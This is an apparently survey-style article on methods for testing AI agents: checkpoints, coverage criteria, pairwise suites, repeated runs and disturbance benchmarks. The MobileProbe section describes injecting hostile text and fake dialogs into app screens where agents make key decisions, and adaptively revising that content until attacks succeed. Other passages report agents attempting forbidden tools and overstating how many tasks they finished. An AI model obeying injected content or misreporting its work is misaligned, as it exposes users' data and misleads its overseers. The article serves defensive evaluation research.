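Some states are hard to reach because they are many steps away. A tester may want to check what happens late in a game or after a long series of edits to a document. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 50-step route succeeds less than 8% of the time, and the tester has to repeat the route for every new version of the software.

Testers have long avoided this by saving a starting point. GUIRipper, for instance, can begin from different snapshots of an app, such as an empty inbox and one with messages, but a person has to prepare them. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) automates the preparation. Its agent reads a plain-language test case and the program's source code, then writes a checkpoint, a file that describes the starting state, how to restore it, which actions to test and what should happen afterwards. Another agent sets up an interface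 once for each program, and this interface loads the checkpoint into the running software.

The team tested the method on 61 tasks in ten programs. Seven of the programs are games, which account for 46 of the tasks, and the other three are JupyterLab, LibreOffice and Blender. The team compared three approaches, running 549 trials of each across three language models. The baseline was Agent S3, an existing computer-use agent.

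| Approach | Reached the starting state | Completed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 from the opening screen | 7.8% | 0% |
| Agent S3 from a checkpoint | 36.6% | 10.4% |
| StatePortal, which also performs the tested action through code | 38.4% | 27.5% |

Checkpoints clearly helped, but creating a valid one was still the main difficulty because more than 60% of trials never reached the right starting state. The newer GPT-6 Astra did better on the same tasks. Agent S3 using that model completed none of the tasks from the opening screen and 14.2% from a checkpoint, and StatePortal completed 30.6%.

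The middle row is the most relevant for testing agents. StatePortal's higher score comes partly from bypassing the screen, so it does not measure how well an agent reads and clicks. To test how an agent behaves in a deep state, a tester would restore the checkpoint and then let the agent use the interface normally.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back the right data but display the wrong screen. Peng and colleagues therefore required both a check of the program's internal state and a vision model's check of a screenshot. In a separate test with 80 deliberately spoiled images, the visual check caught 77 faults that the internal check could not detect.

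Once created, a checkpoint can be reused without calling a language model. In 1,361 replays of 112 checkpoints, 98.9% gave the original verdict, and the median replay took 0.42 seconds. But the method needs access to the source code, which rules out most commercial apps and websites that a tester does not own.

### Finding where outsiders can place content

For security testing, the most useful screens are those that display content from other people. An agent may visit hundreds of screens without risk before it opens one of these, such as a stranger's product review. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MobileProbe, that looks for such screens in Android apps and tests whether agents obey what they read there.

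MobileProbe explores more narrowly than Monkey or APE. An agent carries out ordinary tasks from an existing benchmark, MobileWorld, while the system saves each screenshot and the structure of each screen. MobileProbe then groups the screens by type. It identifies a type, such as a message thread, by the features that stay the same across a group, and a particular example by the features that vary, such as the contact's name. This is another two-level state abstraction, and it lets the system recognise both "a conversation" and "the conversation this task is about".

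A person then specifies where outsiders could plausibly write, such as the product titles, descriptions and reviews in a shopping app. MobileProbe combines these places with the screen types to make reusable templates.

To test an agent, the system first records the route it takes through a task without an attack. It finds the screens on that route that match a template and chooses one where the agent is about to make an important decision. On the next run, a monitoring app displays the test content when the agent reaches that screen and records whether the content appeared. The content is either text within an ordinary item, such as an email, or a fake dialog box.

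The benchmark has 83 test cases across 12 apps. Jin and colleagues compared where MobileProbe placed test content with two alternatives: places a security expert had chosen in advance, and places MobileProbe had chosen for a different agent. They measured how often the agent finished a run without encountering the test content.

| Agent | Expert's fixed place | Place chosen for another agent | Place chosen for this agent |
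|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model for locating buttons | 12.0% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 22.9% | 15.7% | 6.0% |

With the expert's placements, GUI-Owl, the agent most likely to leave the expected route, missed the content in the equivalent of 19 of the 83 cases. An ordinary benchmark would have counted those cases as successful resistance. Choosing placements for each agent reduced GUI-Owl's misses to the equivalent of five cases. Some misses remain because an agent does not always take the same route twice.

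MobileProbe also revises content that fails, making up to 15 live attempts per task. Its attack success rate was between 85.1% and 86.3% for all three agents. Fixed templates from earlier benchmarks, shown in the same places, succeeded in 6.8% of cases against Gemini and 34.5% against GUI-Owl. Most of the difference therefore came from adapting the content.

These results apply to screens that the benchmark tasks visited. Jin and colleagues kept a case involving malicious text only if the agent's normal route passed through a matching screen, and an app may have other places for outside content that no task reached. A general explorer could look for those places, but a person would still need to judge who can write there. Adaptive placement makes agents' exposure to the content more equal than fixed placement does, but two agents may encounter it on different screens, so the test is no longer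 identical for both.

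## What can be covered when the agent is the thing under test?

MobileProbe works from a list of the places where an agent will see other people's content during a task. Testers could list several other things, and a suite that covers one list completely may leave another untouched.

### Six possible lists

| What testers count | What testing every item could reveal | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
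| App states visited | Screens where the agent gets lost | Hostile content on a familiar screen |
| Places where outside content appears | Routes by which an attacker's text reaches the agent | Weaknesses that depend on the wording |
| Disturbance types | Poor handling of pop-ups, delays and network errors | Attacks, and disturbances that nobody listed |
| Attack techniques | Kinds of manipulation that work | New techniques, and old ones in untried places |
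| Declared tools and permissions | Tools the agent never uses, and forbidden ones it tries to use | Harmful uses of permitted tools |
| Code around the model | Crashes, leaks and mishandled model output | Bad choices by the model |

A single run can count towards several lists. Suppose a mail agent opens a calendar invitation containing a hidden instruction and forwards a private thread to a stranger, while a chat notification covers part of the screen. The run adds an entry to each of the lists of screens, places, disturbances, attack techniques and tools, but it does not show which of these affected the outcome. To find out whether the notification contributed, the tester has to repeat the run without it.

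Testers can count an agent's tools and code exactly because developers have written them down, but nobody can list every possible disturbance or attack technique. So 100% coverage of disturbances or attack techniques means only that the testers tried everything on their own list.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much a safety benchmark leaves out. Its system, SafeAudit, tests agents that call tools such as email or payment functions, using simulated users who mean no harm. A language model turns the benchmark's test cases into short rules, each of which would have prevented one of the failures. SafeAudit also generates 500 new test cases. The researchers then add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and remove each new case that becomes safe. Cases that are still unsafe at the end count as uncovered.

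Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, more than 20% of the new cases remained unsafe. The main experiments used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, which may ignore a rule even when it applies. If so, the benchmark did cover the problem, and the 20% figure is too high. The figure also depends on which cases the generator happened to produce. Chen and colleagues accept that there is no limit to the possible unsafe situations, and present the result as a relative measure.

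### Tools, permissions and handovers

Developers' own declarations make a much firmer list. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Nafiseh Kahani and Mojtaba Bagherzadeh studied workflows in which several agents share a job. They represent each workflow as a coordination graph with two kinds of node, agents and tools, and three kinds of edge:

- An *allowed* edge joins an agent to a tool that it may use.
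- A *restricted* edge joins an agent to a tool that it must not use.
- A *delegation* edge joins an agent to another agent that can take over the conversation.

The main example is an airline's customer service workflow from the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A triage agent receives each request and passes it to either a question-answering agent, which has a lookup tool, or a seat-booking agent, which has a tool for changing seats. Both can pass the conversation back. Each tool is allowed for one agent and restricted for the other two.

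The four coverage criteria require the tests to reach every agent (3 items here), exercise every allowed edge (2), produce explicit evidence about every restricted edge (4) and follow every delegation edge (4). That makes 13 items. The score for each criterion is

Cov(*X*, *O*, *W*) = (items in *O* for which at least one test in *X* satisfies *W*) ÷ (all items in *O*)

where *X* is the test suite, *O* is the list of items and *W* is the rule for deciding whether a test provided the evidence. If a list is empty, the score is 1, so a workflow that forbids nothing gets full marks for its restrictions.

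Suppose that in the only test, a passenger asks for a window seat. The triage agent passes the request to the seat-booking agent, which changes the seat. The task succeeds, but the test covers only two of three agents, one of two allowed edges, one of four delegation edges and no restricted edges.

To fill such gaps, Kahani and Bagherzadeh had a language model write a user request for each item, without naming the agent or tool it was meant to reach. The system ran the request, checked the record of the agents' actions and let the model revise the wording, with up to five attempts per item. In one workflow, the model had to get a general assistant to hand over to a Spanish-speaking one. The general assistant answered the first three requests itself, twice in Spanish. The fourth request offered a choice between a reply in Spanish and a transfer, and the assistant handed over.

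Across ten workflows, the tests exercised 45 of 65 allowed edges (69%) and 31 of 41 delegation edges (76%). The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the lists of 65 and 41 edges fit its total of 403 items.

Most of the misses were either targets two or more handovers from the starting agent, which the requests did not reach, or items that may have been impossible to cover. One investment workflow accounts for 11 of the 20 missed allowed edges, and many of its "tools" were handovers that the test system could not call as tools. Items that can't be covered lower the score, as greyed-out menu items do in an event-flow graph.

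### Why a forbidden action has to be provoked

In the airline test above, the triage agent never changed a seat, which it is forbidden to do, but nothing in the test prompted it to. If the absence of a forbidden call counted as evidence, a suite could cover every restriction using only unrelated requests, such as questions about the weather. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore require a recorded event, such as a refusal or a blocked attempt, before counting a restriction as covered.

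Agents in the experiment had dummy versions of the forbidden tools, which recorded and refused any attempt to use them. The language model then wrote requests designed to make each agent try these tools. In one workflow, a request for recent viral posts led a social media agent to try a web search tool it was not allowed to use.

The requests tested all 248 restricted edges and provoked violations at 23 of them. Attempted coverage, the share of listed items that testers tried at least once, was therefore 100%. Successful coverage, the share at which at least one test made the agent fail, was 9.3%. For restrictions, low successful coverage is a good sign only if attempted coverage is high, and even then the tests may have been weak.

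Some of the requests probably never reached the agent they were meant to test. In the airline workflow, requests about seats went to the seat-booking agent, which was allowed to handle them. That is good routing, but it doesn't show what the question-answering agent would do with the same requests.

The count of 23 may also be too low because it includes only each test's target edge, while the coverage formula accepts evidence from any test in the suite. The paper reports no violations for the airline's four restricted edges, but during a test aimed at the seat-booking agent, the triage agent tried to use the lookup tool, which it is also forbidden to use.

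One large workflow also lowers the overall violation rate. It has 132 of the 248 restricted edges but only six violations, and excluding it raises the rate from 9.3% to 14.7%. All the results come from a single run of the experiment with one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and simulated tools.

Full coverage would not show that the agents gave good answers. In another test on the airline workflow, the tools returned garbled data, and an agent sometimes turned it into a plausible reply. The test still passed because the rule checked only that the agent called the tool, didn't crash and gave a reply without the raw error message.

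These are tool workflows, and the method does not transfer directly to agents that work through a screen. A computer-use agent has a few general tools, such as "left click", and can use the same tool to dismiss a pop-up or send a payment. A tester could cover most of Anthropic's 17 actions in one task. A more useful list would name what the clicks do in the app (send, delete, pay, share) and which of these the user has authorised. Testers would then need to provoke the unauthorised ones, for example by asking for a draft email when the Send button is in view.

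### The code around the model

Anthropic's sample loop is short, but working agents have much more code around the model. This code, called the harness, builds prompts, interprets the model's replies, runs tools, stores the history and handles errors. Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, has about 71,000 lines of code.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how much of this code developers test in ten popular open-source agents. They focused on code that depends on the model's output, which they found by tracing that output through the program. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of that code's lines and 41% of its branches. Branch coverage ranged from 7% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 83% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. Browser Use, the closest of the ten to a computer-use agent, reached 25%.

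The team also examined 700 randomly chosen decision points in this code. The tests missed half of them entirely and tried every outcome at only 26%. Coverage was best where developers could easily list the possible inputs. The tests tried every outcome at 38% of the decisions about tool calls, but at only 18% of those about recovering from errors and 14% of those about coordinating the agent's work. Error-recovery code runs when a page fails to load or a tool breaks, so a suite that skips it leaves the harness's response to many disturbances untested.

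Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for the untested code. Within two hours per project, it raised branch coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25 percentage points. In a separate search of recent versions, it found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, which replaces passwords and other secrets with placeholders before saving a record of its work. The replacement code missed secrets in a list inside another list. HarnessTester built an action with a fake credential in that position, saved the history and found the credential in the file. A test that checked only the screen would have missed the bug, because the agent could complete its task normally and leak the secret afterwards.

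Tests often miss faults in the code they reach. In another experiment, the team told HarnessTester which functions had contained 250 past bugs, and it detected 43 of them. The best competing tools detected two. Harness tests also normally replace the model with scripted replies, so they can check that the program blocks a dangerous action if the model requests it, but not whether the real model would request it after reading a hostile email.

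### What one average hides

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, combines five coverage measures in a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after an update.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Share of available tools used at least once | One trivial call counts as full use |
| Path | Distinct action sequences seen, divided by an estimate of how many exist | Can fall as testing continues |
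| State | Number of distinct states seen, converted to a score below 1 | Depends on a constant chosen by the tester |
| Boundary | Share of extreme input values tried, such as an empty list | Someone has to choose extremes for text |
| Model | Share of the intended language models tested | Ignores how much testing each received |

The path measure uses an estimated total because nobody can list every path an agent might follow. The estimate comes from a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If testers have seen *d* different paths, *f*₁ of them once and *f*₂ of them twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). Many paths seen only once suggest that many others remain undiscovered.

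For example, suppose testers have seen ten paths, two of them once and two of them twice. The estimated total is 11, and coverage is 91%. If the next run follows a new path, they have seen 11 paths, three of them once, so the estimate rises to 13.25 and coverage falls to 83%. The fall is reasonable, since the new path suggests that the agent's behavior is more varied than it seemed. But a manager who sees only the score might think that testing had become less thorough.

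State coverage is 1 − e^(−*n*/*λ*), where *n* is the number of distinct states seen and *λ* is the number the tester expects. With 50 states seen, the score is 86% if *λ* is 25 and 39% if *λ* is 100. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this is circular, because testers need results to set *λ* and need *λ* to interpret the results.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product). Bhardwaj prefers it to an ordinary average because it penalises imbalance, and a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero. It can still hide large gaps, as two hypothetical suites show.

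| | Tool | Path | State | Boundary | Model | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Suite B | 100% | 12.5% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Suite A leaves half the tools unused, while Suite B uses them all but covers only an eighth of the estimated paths, so the two need different extra tests. A suite that tests only one of the four intended models would still score 76% overall if its other scores were perfect.

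The average also excludes anything the five measures don't cover. A suite could score close to 100% on all five without including a pop-up or a hostile email. Bhardwaj's experiments did not cover adversarial settings, and the paper reports no coverage scores from their 7,605 runs.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes the opposite approach to reliability measures, keeping each one separate and setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins. If testers applied this approach to coverage and required at least 25% on every measure, Suite A would pass and Suite B would fail because its path coverage is below 25%.

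### Covering combinations

A failure may depend on a combination of items from several lists. For example, an agent might handle a pop-up correctly on most screens but click the wrong button when one appears during a payment. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A hypothetical test of a mail agent with 6 screens, 5 disturbances, 4 tasks, 3 placements for outside content and 2 agent settings would have 720 combinations.

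Testers of ordinary software often settle for *t*-way testing, which requires every combination of values for any *t* factors to appear in at least one test. When *t* = 2, known as pairwise testing, every screen must appear with every disturbance, every disturbance with every task, and so on. This takes relatively few tests because each one covers many pairs. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 possible settings but need only six tests to cover every pair.

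*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that combinatorial testing works well for conventional software. Earlier studies of fault reports found that pairwise testing could detect over 70% of faults and 3-way testing about 90%. Another study found that 6-way testing could detect nearly all faults.

The mail example has 155 pairs to cover. Pairwise testing needs at least 30 tests, because the 6 screens and 5 disturbances form 30 pairs and each test can include only one of them. Thirty tests are also enough, as the grid below shows. Each cell is one test, with a number for the task, a lower-case letter for the placement, and X or Y for the agent setting.

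| | Pop-up | Delay | Moved button | Network error | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen 1 | 1aX | 2cX | 3bY | 4aY | 1cX |
| Screen 2 | 2bY | 3aY | 4cX | 1bX | 2aY |
| Screen 3 | 3cX | 4bX | 1aY | 2cY | 3bX |
| Screen 4 | 4aY | 1cY | 2bX | 3aX | 4cY |
| Screen 5 | 1bX | 2aX | 3cY | 4bY | 1aX |
| Screen 6 | 2cY | 3bY | 4aX | 1cX | 2bY |

Each screen appears with all four tasks, all three placements and both settings, and so does each disturbance. Every task also appears with every placement and every setting, and every placement with both settings. But the suite runs only 30 of the 720 full combinations, so it may miss a failure that requires a particular screen, disturbance and task together. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 120 tests.

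Some combinations may also be impossible. For instance, the task of archiving a message may never open the calendar. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest pairwise suite is easy for on-off switches but becomes NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in every case) once some pairs are forbidden. In a small example from Qin and colleagues, a computer system has 36 possible configurations, two of them invalid, and nine tests cover all the valid pairs.

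In a configuration test, the tester can install a particular database, but a tester can't force an agent to visit a particular screen without taking over its clicks. The tester can start the agent at that screen from a checkpoint or wait for it to get there. Either way, the test covers all its intended pairs of screen, disturbance and content only if the agent saw all three, which the tester must confirm from the record of the run.

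Pairwise testing may also find a smaller share of failures in AI models than in conventional software. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in 20 ways and each question in 20 ways, then tried all 400 combinations. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly after each change on its own, 26% to 29% were answered incorrectly under at least one combination. Pairwise suites of 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of these vulnerable questions. Testing the most severe changes first found 65% to 68%, and ordering the tests by other models' failures found about 80%.

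Fewer than 0.6% of all the combined tests failed, or about nine or fewer per vulnerable question out of 400. These models answer one question at a time and do not operate a computer, so the percentages may not apply to agents. But the result suggests that testers should use earlier failures to choose extra tests once they have covered the pairs.

### Running each test more than once

The 30 tests would be enough for a program that always behaved in the same way. If an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is

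1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 5%, it takes 59 runs to raise this chance to 95%.

| Failure rate | Runs per test for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Runs for all 30 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 150 |
| 20% | 14 | 420 |
| 10% | 29 | 870 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,770 |
| 1% | 299 | 8,970 |

Testing the mail agent for failures that occur 5% of the time would therefore take 1,770 runs for the 30 tests, or 42,480 for all 720 combinations. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so the 1,770 runs would cost roughly $9,000 to $27,000. Even then, if all 30 tests had a 5% failure rate, the chance of seeing every test fail at least once would be only about 22%.

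A computer-use agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3 ten times on each OSWorld task, using GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On the roughly 42% it solved only some of the time, a single run could have produced either result.

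An overall score can hide variation between runs. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both of two runs of 278 tasks when it worked from the screen image alone. Between the runs, 17.3% of the tasks, about 48, changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, but these changes cancelled out in the overall score.

Turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words doesn't make an agent's results repeatable, because the computer can still respond differently from run to run. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with UI-TARS-1.5, it succeeded in 29.0% of individual runs but completed only 20.5% of tasks in all three attempts. When they made cosmetic changes to the screen that many state abstractions would ignore, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts fell from 61% to 56%.

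*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls for running each task five times and excluding runs that fail for outside reasons, such as a crashed test computer. Five runs would expose many unstable tasks, but they have only a 23% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs.

Testers can save runs by deciding which items need the most evidence. In the mail grid, each disturbance appears in six tests, so running every test ten times, for 300 runs in total, would give each disturbance 60 runs. That is enough to detect a disturbance that causes failures 5% of the time regardless of the screen or task, but not a failure that occurs only with one screen and one disturbance, because that pair would get just ten runs.

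Testers can also stop early when the evidence is clear. Bhardwaj's framework uses a sequential test, which checks the results after each run. In his experiments, it stopped after 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, though this was an easy case because every run passed.

When the evidence is unclear, the framework returns "inconclusive" instead of a pass or a fail. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and passes 45 of 50 runs. Its observed success rate is 90%, but the plausible range for its true rate is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The same 90% over 200 runs would be a pass. A coverage report could use the same label for items that testers have reached but not run often enough to judge.

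## Which everyday disturbances do existing robustness tests cover?

A tester who shows an agent a pop-up still needs an oracle, a way to judge whether the run was correct. Metamorphic testing makes this easier by comparing two runs. The tester defines a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outcome should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. If the two runs break this rule, something has gone wrong, even if the tester never worked out the right answer.

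*LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) illustrates the idea with the function *f*(*x*) = *x*². Doubling *x* should multiply the output by four. If a program returns 9 for 3 and 30 for 6, at least one answer is wrong, because 30 is not four times 9.

Bhardwaj gives a general form for testing agents. A known change *φ* turns an input *x* into a second input *x*′ = *φ*(*x*), and the agent's runs on the two inputs must satisfy a relation *R*(*A*(*x*), *A*(*x*′)). For example, *x* might be a hotel booking on an ordinary website and *x*′ the same booking with a cookie banner on the page. The agent should book the same room in both runs.

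### Comparing end states

An agent may complete the same task with different clicks each time, so the relation should not require matching actions. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compares end states instead. One task asks the agent to book a meeting called "Review" at 09:00 on 1 January 2026. Runs with the original request and with a rewording that means the same thing should both leave that meeting in the calendar, whether or not the agent checks for conflicts first.

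Formally, each relation is a pair (*φ*, *ψ*), where *φ* changes the task description and *ψ* states how the end state should change. Usually it should not change, and the condition becomes

*v*(*S*_f, *S*₀) = *v*(*S*′_f, *S*₀)

Here *S*₀ is the starting state, *S*_f and *S*′_f are the two end states, and *v* is a check that returns 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not.

This version still needs a check for each task, but testers can write each check once and reuse it for every rewording of that task. The condition also holds when both runs fail, so testers have to report the success rate as well.

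Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. The agents called tools directly and did not use a screen. Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% after changes such as synonyms, reordered requirements and irrelevant details, a difference of 14 failures with 160 runs per condition. Its success rate fell to 84.0% when Gupta combined rewording with tool faults, such as timeouts and incomplete replies.

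When an agent's behavior varies from run to run, a single difference in outcome between a clean run and a disturbed run is weak evidence that the agent isn't robust. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with or without a cookie banner, a clean run and a run with the banner will still have different outcomes 18% of the time, so the tester has to repeat both.

### When the disturbance changes the task

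A relation is valid only if the right outcome really does stay the same. Compare these two:

- **Valid:** if a cookie banner appears and the agent can close it, the task should end in the same state.
- **Invalid:** if a login page appears and the agent has no password, the task should end in the same state.

In the second case, the agent should stop and ask the user to log in. A tester who compared end states would fail an agent that did this, and might pass one that found a password in the user's files and used it without permission.

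*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds waiting and asking a human for help to the usual clicks and typing. For *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people perform a sample of the disturbed tasks first, to confirm that each task still meant the same thing and was still possible.

### Recorded screens and live interruptions

GUI-Robust contains 5,318 tasks recorded on 392 websites and Windows applications. In 200 of them, one of seven disturbances occurs: an action has no effect, a page loads slowly, the network drops, or a login page, captcha, advertisement or cookie banner appears. The agent sees recorded screenshots and predicts the next action at each step. It passes only if every action and click position matches the recording.

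| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Disturbed tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 21.6% | 4.7% |
| CogAgent-9B | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 0% | 0% |

All five models are old, and the last three did so badly on ordinary tasks that their scores could hardly fall. They often chose the right kind of action but clicked in the wrong place. The two columns also come from different tasks, 302 ordinary and 197 disturbed, so the disturbances may not explain the whole gap.

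Recorded screens cannot respond to the agent. On the classified-ads site 58.com, UI-TARS encountered an unexpected login page and tried to click the site's name again. Yang and colleagues note that this would have started an endless loop on the real site, but a test using recorded screens can only mark the click as wrong.

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts agents while they operate live Android apps. Its software reads the current screen and triggers an interruption when certain words appear. In a map app, for example, a location permission request appears once the screen shows at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine". If the agent accepts, the phone's settings open and the agent has to navigate back. If it refuses, the app closes. A task passes if the final screen meets a set condition, such as a video's like button reading "Liked", so the agent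 can take detours.

The tests covered five agents, all now old, on 152 tasks in seven apps. The last column counts only tasks that the agent completed without an interruption and gives the share it also completed with one.

| Agent | Without interruption | With interruption | Share of solved tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
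| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 39.6% |

The last column is meant to separate robustness from general ability, but random variation between runs also affects it. GPT-4o's percentages correspond to 105 tasks solved without interruptions, 92 with them and 70 in both conditions. With interruptions, it failed 35 tasks it had solved without them and solved 22 it had failed. Interruptions are unlikely to have helped with 22 tasks, so many of these changes were probably random. If so, 66.7% (70 of 105) understates GPT-4o's robustness.

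Robustness also depends on how an agent can dismiss an interruption. Many pop-ups offered two buttons, such as "Install Now" and "Close", and agents usually chose "Close". When Chen and colleagues left only the harder option, the share of previously solved tasks that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still solved fell from 96.2% to 41.3%, and the share for AgentCPM-GUI-8B fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. A test that always includes a close button would miss this weakness.

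After dealing with an interruption, an agent may also have to redo work that was lost. In one run, the JD.com shopping app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a book title into the search box. GPT-4o reopened the app and returned to the search page, but pressed the search button without typing the title again. The action history still listed the earlier typing, but the box now held a suggested search.

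### When one click is no longer enough

For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten working websites and ran 149 tasks on them in seven settings, one clean and six disturbed. Each task has checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. The scores below are the average share of checkpoints that eight models passed.

| Setting | What changes | Average score |
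|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Noise | The page's code contains split-up text and decoy elements | 50% |
| Chaos | Items change size, angle or position | 46% |
| Failure | Actions fail at random, with a 35% probability | 46% |
| Pop-up | Windows with varying instructions interrupt the task | 43% |
| Double click, explained | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page gives the rule | 31% |
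| Double click, unexplained | The same, but a single click only selects the item | 26% |

With unexplained double clicks, the best model, o4-mini, fell from 61.4% on the clean sites to 33.7%. GPT-5.2 fell from 55.5% to 23.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 from 55.0% to 28.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 59.3% to 28.9%. The other four models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every setting, so the disturbed tasks were still possible.

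Few real websites require double clicks, so these scores don't measure how often agents would fail in everyday use. But the agents were poor at noticing that an action had not worked. With unexplained double clicks, GPT-5.2 averaged 95.7 of the 100 allowed steps, compared with 66.4 on the clean sites. Agents also reported success far too often, in the worst case claiming to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had.

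### Noise on websites and phones

RealGUINoise, from September 2026, covers more kinds of disturbance than the other benchmarks and tests newer models. It has 172 web tasks and 35 Android tasks, with 42 types of disturbance in four categories. Wu and colleagues tested seven agents, using two models that already have successors. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Browser-Use, OpenManus, Self-Operating Computer, WebVoyager Agent, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent ran on GPT-5.5.

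Each agent attempted each task three times without the disturbance and three times with it, and passed in each condition if at least one of the three attempts succeeded. All seven agents did worse with disturbances. Self-Operating Computer, the strongest web agent, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager Agent fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents both scored 40.0% without disturbances, but Mobile-Agent-E fell to 25.7% with them and AppAgent to 8.6%. There were only 35 phone tasks, so Mobile-Agent-E went from 14 passes to nine, and AppAgent from 14 to three.

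Allowing three attempts hides unreliable behavior. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would be expected to pass 87.5% of them.

The team also measured how often the agents avoided unsafe actions and consequences. Claude Computer Use's safety score fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, and AppAgent's from 100% to 54.3%. Some of the disturbances are deceptive, such as fake search bars and invisible frames that intercept clicks, and some lead to a page with a message that the agent has been hijacked. These are closer to attacks than to everyday disturbances, so the scores combine the effects of both.

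Even when an agent succeeded both with and without disturbances, it often took different steps. The number of edits needed to turn the clean run's steps into the disturbed run's averaged 81% of the clean run's length. Two clean runs would also differ, so the disturbances did not cause all of this difference. But a tester who required matching actions would have marked many successful runs as failures.

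Results for different kinds of disturbance are hard to compare across benchmarks because the benchmarks categorize disturbances differently. In RealGUINoise, timing disturbances reduced the pass rate most, by a relative 35.3%, and visual ones least, by 16.0%. *PrecogUI* (2026) reports that pop-ups and notifications cut the success rate by more than 20 percentage points on average, while black screens and freezes cut it by about 10. These findings may not conflict, since *PrecogUI* groups notifications with pop-ups and RealGUINoise counts phone notifications as a timing problem.

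A benchmark made up of short tasks could also make agents look more robust than they are. In *PrecogUI*, every model completed more than 91% of tasks shorter than five steps.

### Recovering from a mistake

An agent may also have to recover from its own mistakes. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark for this. They collected failed runs by 12 agents on desktop tasks, and experts identified the action that caused each failure. The resulting 1,216 test cases cover 11 types of error.

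Each test starts from a saved copy of the computer. The software replays the correct early steps, then the mistake, then up to five more steps that followed it. The agent under test then takes over, with those steps as its history. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed and how often it recognised the error as soon as it took over.

| Agent | One step after the mistake | Three steps after | Five steps after | Recognised the error |
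|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| RoTS-32B | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 58.8% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

GPT-5.1, which is no longer current, recognised about a third of the errors with or without Jedi-7B, a separate model that locates items on the screen. But it recovered far more often with Jedi-7B, which suggests that its main difficulty was clicking accurately. The team trained its own model, RoTS-32B, on examples of recovery.

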